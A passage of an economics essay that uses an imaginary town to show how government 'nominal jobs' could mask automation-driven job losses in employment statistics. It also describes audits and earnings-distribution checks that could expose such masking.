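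Nominal jobs, which pay people for work that nobody needs, are one way to do it. Suppose the government of the imaginary town has promised an employment-population ratio of 60 percent. After the 60 layoffs, it hires all 60 people at $7.25 an hour to watch the software that replaced them, either for one hour a week or full time:

| | Before the layoffs | After the layoffs | With one-hour jobs | With full-time nominal jobs |
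|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-population ratio | 60.0 percent | 54.0 percent | 60.0 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Paid hours per adult | 24.0 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| Earnings per adult | $33,600 | $32,400 | $32,423 | $33,305 |
| Labor share | 60.0 percent | 54.0 percent | 54.0 percent | 54.7 percent |

The one-hour jobs cost the town less than $23,000 a year and fully restore the ratio, but hours and earnings still show the loss. Full-time nominal jobs cost about $905,000 and restore hours as well. If the town paid the 60 people their old salaries of $20,000 each, earnings per adult would also recover. Even the labor share rises slightly, because national accounts value government output at cost.

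Such jobs may still be good for the people who hold them, and some would turn out to be useful. But they would keep the loss of economic relevance from showing up in any headcount. An auditor could look for them by checking whether the software runs just as well when the workers are away. If it does, production doesn't depend on them.

The cohort earnings share could be manipulated in the same way, because a government could pay every 20-year-old just enough to pass the floor of $7,540 a year. Statisticians could catch this by publishing the whole distribution of earnings. If the number of people earning between $7,540 and $7,800 suddenly tripled while the number earning $20,000 stayed the same, a subsidy would be a more likely explanation than a recovery in demand for young workers.
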